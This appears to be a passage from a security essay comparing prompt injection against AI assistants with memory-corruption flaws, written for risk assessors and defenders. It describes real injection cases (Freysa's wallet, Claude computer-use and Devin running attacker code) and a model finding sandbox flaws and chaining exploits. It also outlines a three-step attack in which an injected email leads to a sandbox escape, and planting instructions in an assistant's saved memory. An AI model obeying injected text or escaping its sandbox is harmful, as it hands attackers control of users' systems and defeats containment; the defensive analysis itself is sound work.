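A few failed injections don't prove that an assistant is safe, because the same injected text may fail many times before it works. The person who emptied Freysa's wallet succeeded on the public's 482nd attempt. Some memory exploits are unreliable too, especially those that depend on exact timing, so security engineers are used to repeated testing. For memory flaws, they can use AddressSanitizer, which detects the forbidden access itself. When Anthropic used it to check 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. Engineers have no dependable way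 to recognise a successful injection, because no such tool can detect whether a command to open a window came from the user's wishes or a stranger's.

A fix achieves more against memory corruption than against context manipulation. Correcting a length check permanently removes one memory flaw, and Rust prevents most memory flaws. Google's fix for the notification attack was quicker than patching millions of phones, but it left the underlying weakness in place. A fixable flaw is still dangerous until someone fixes it, though, and the Glasswing backlog shows how long that can take. A risk model should therefore record whether a fix is possible, whether one exists, and whether it has reached the device.

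The incentives to prevent each problem also differ. Vander Stoep reports that Google has to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. A company can therefore adopt Rust to save time and also improve security. Brodt and colleagues, who reviewed defences against promptware, conclude that every method that prevents attacks, rather than only making them less likely, significantly reduces what the application can do, so a company that adopts one has to sell a less capable assistant. CaMeL's lower task completion is one example.

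Permissions are a better guide to harm from injection than from memory corruption. An injected instruction can normally misuse only the tools the assistant has, so removing the tool that opens windows normally prevents an injection from opening them. Someone who exploits a memory flaw may start with one program's permissions and use further flaws to gain more. For example, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape two layers of sandboxing. An assistant's list of tools gives a reasonable first estimate of the worst case, provided the tools do only what is in their descriptions.

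Memory corruption also tends to leave more technical evidence than an injection does. The overflow that Google caught in its Rust code crashed the program because Android surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages, areas that no program may touch. Even so, the crash report didn't clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed the response. An injection causes no crash. Charrier and colleagues note that manufacturers similarly find design flaws in business software harder to detect because the software behaves as designed. Assistant developers may learn more from people who investigate such flaws than from specialists in memory corruption.

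### Borrowed terms

Security engineers have reused many older terms for these attacks, and some have misleading associations. Nassi and colleagues use "control flow integrity" for a defence that can amount to asking the user a question. In the original defence against memory corruption, software or hardware enforces the check, and nobody has to make a judgement while the program runs.

A confirmation prompt depends on a person who may be tired, driving or, as in Yair's attack, answering a different question. An assessor who sees the familiar name might assume the prompt is as reliable as the original. The stricter version of Nassi and colleagues' rule, which involves no prompt, fits the name better. So does CaMeL's fixed plan, because an interpreter enforces it.

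The term "privilege escalation" also fits only loosely. On a computer, it means gaining permissions that an account did not have. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no such accounts, and use "privilege" for its willingness to do things it has been trained or told not to do. A jailbreak can make the model willing to unlock a door, but the model still can't do so without a connection to the lock. Taking away a tool therefore protects more reliably than training the model not to use it.

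Other ideas carry over well. Programs can be given only the access they need, risky code can be isolated, and several defences can be placed in a row. None of these depends on recognising the attacker's text. Under the kill chain model, defenders also assume that hostile text will get in and try to interrupt the later stages. However, Brodt and colleagues found many defences against the first two stages but, among the later ones, only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. A short attack also offers few places to interrupt it, since only a word of thanks and one command came between the hostile invitation and the open window.

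Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a "Rule of 2" that closely resembles Meta's rule for agents. Chromium developers should not combine untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges in the same piece of code. When they need both untrusted input and high privileges, they can rewrite the code in a safer language. Vander Stoep reports that Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions. Agent developers have no equivalent of Rust, so they have to give up some untrusted text, some access or some freedom to act.

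### An injection and a software flaw in one attack

Some attacks begin with an injection and continue with ordinary malware, so treating the two risks as alternatives also misses attacks that combine them. In two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, one against Claude's computer-use feature and one against the coding agent Devin, a web page led the agent to run the attacker's code. The code then installed a conventional program that gave the attacker lasting remote control.

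A sandbox is meant to stop this, but it is also software and can have memory flaws. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps virtual machines separate from the host computer they run on. The flaw let code inside a virtual machine write to the host's memory, but the model could not use it to escape. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such languages allow exceptions for code that must handle memory directly, and the flaw was in one of those exceptions.

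With a more useful flaw of this kind, a combined attack could go as follows:

1. The assistant reads a hostile email and runs a command inside its sandbox.
2. The command starts a program that exploits a memory flaw in the sandbox.
3. The program now runs on the host computer, where it can reach files and accounts that the assistant could not.

Assessors who rate the injection and the sandbox flaw separately could miss this danger. One may accept the injection because the sandbox limits the harm, while another may consider the sandbox flaw less urgent because an attacker must already be running code inside. Each assumes that the other barrier will hold. If the injection works in 0.5% of attempts and the escape works half the time, the combined attack succeeds in 0.25% of attempts, or once in 400 emails on average. A successful attack gives the attacker control of the whole computer, so assessors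 should score the complete route as a separate threat.

A memory-corruption flaw can also be the first step in context manipulation. An attacker who briefly controls a phone through such a flaw could add an instruction to the assistant's saved memory or schedule a task. A security update would fix the flaw but leave the instruction or task in place. If it is stored in the user's online account, replacing the phone would not remove it either.
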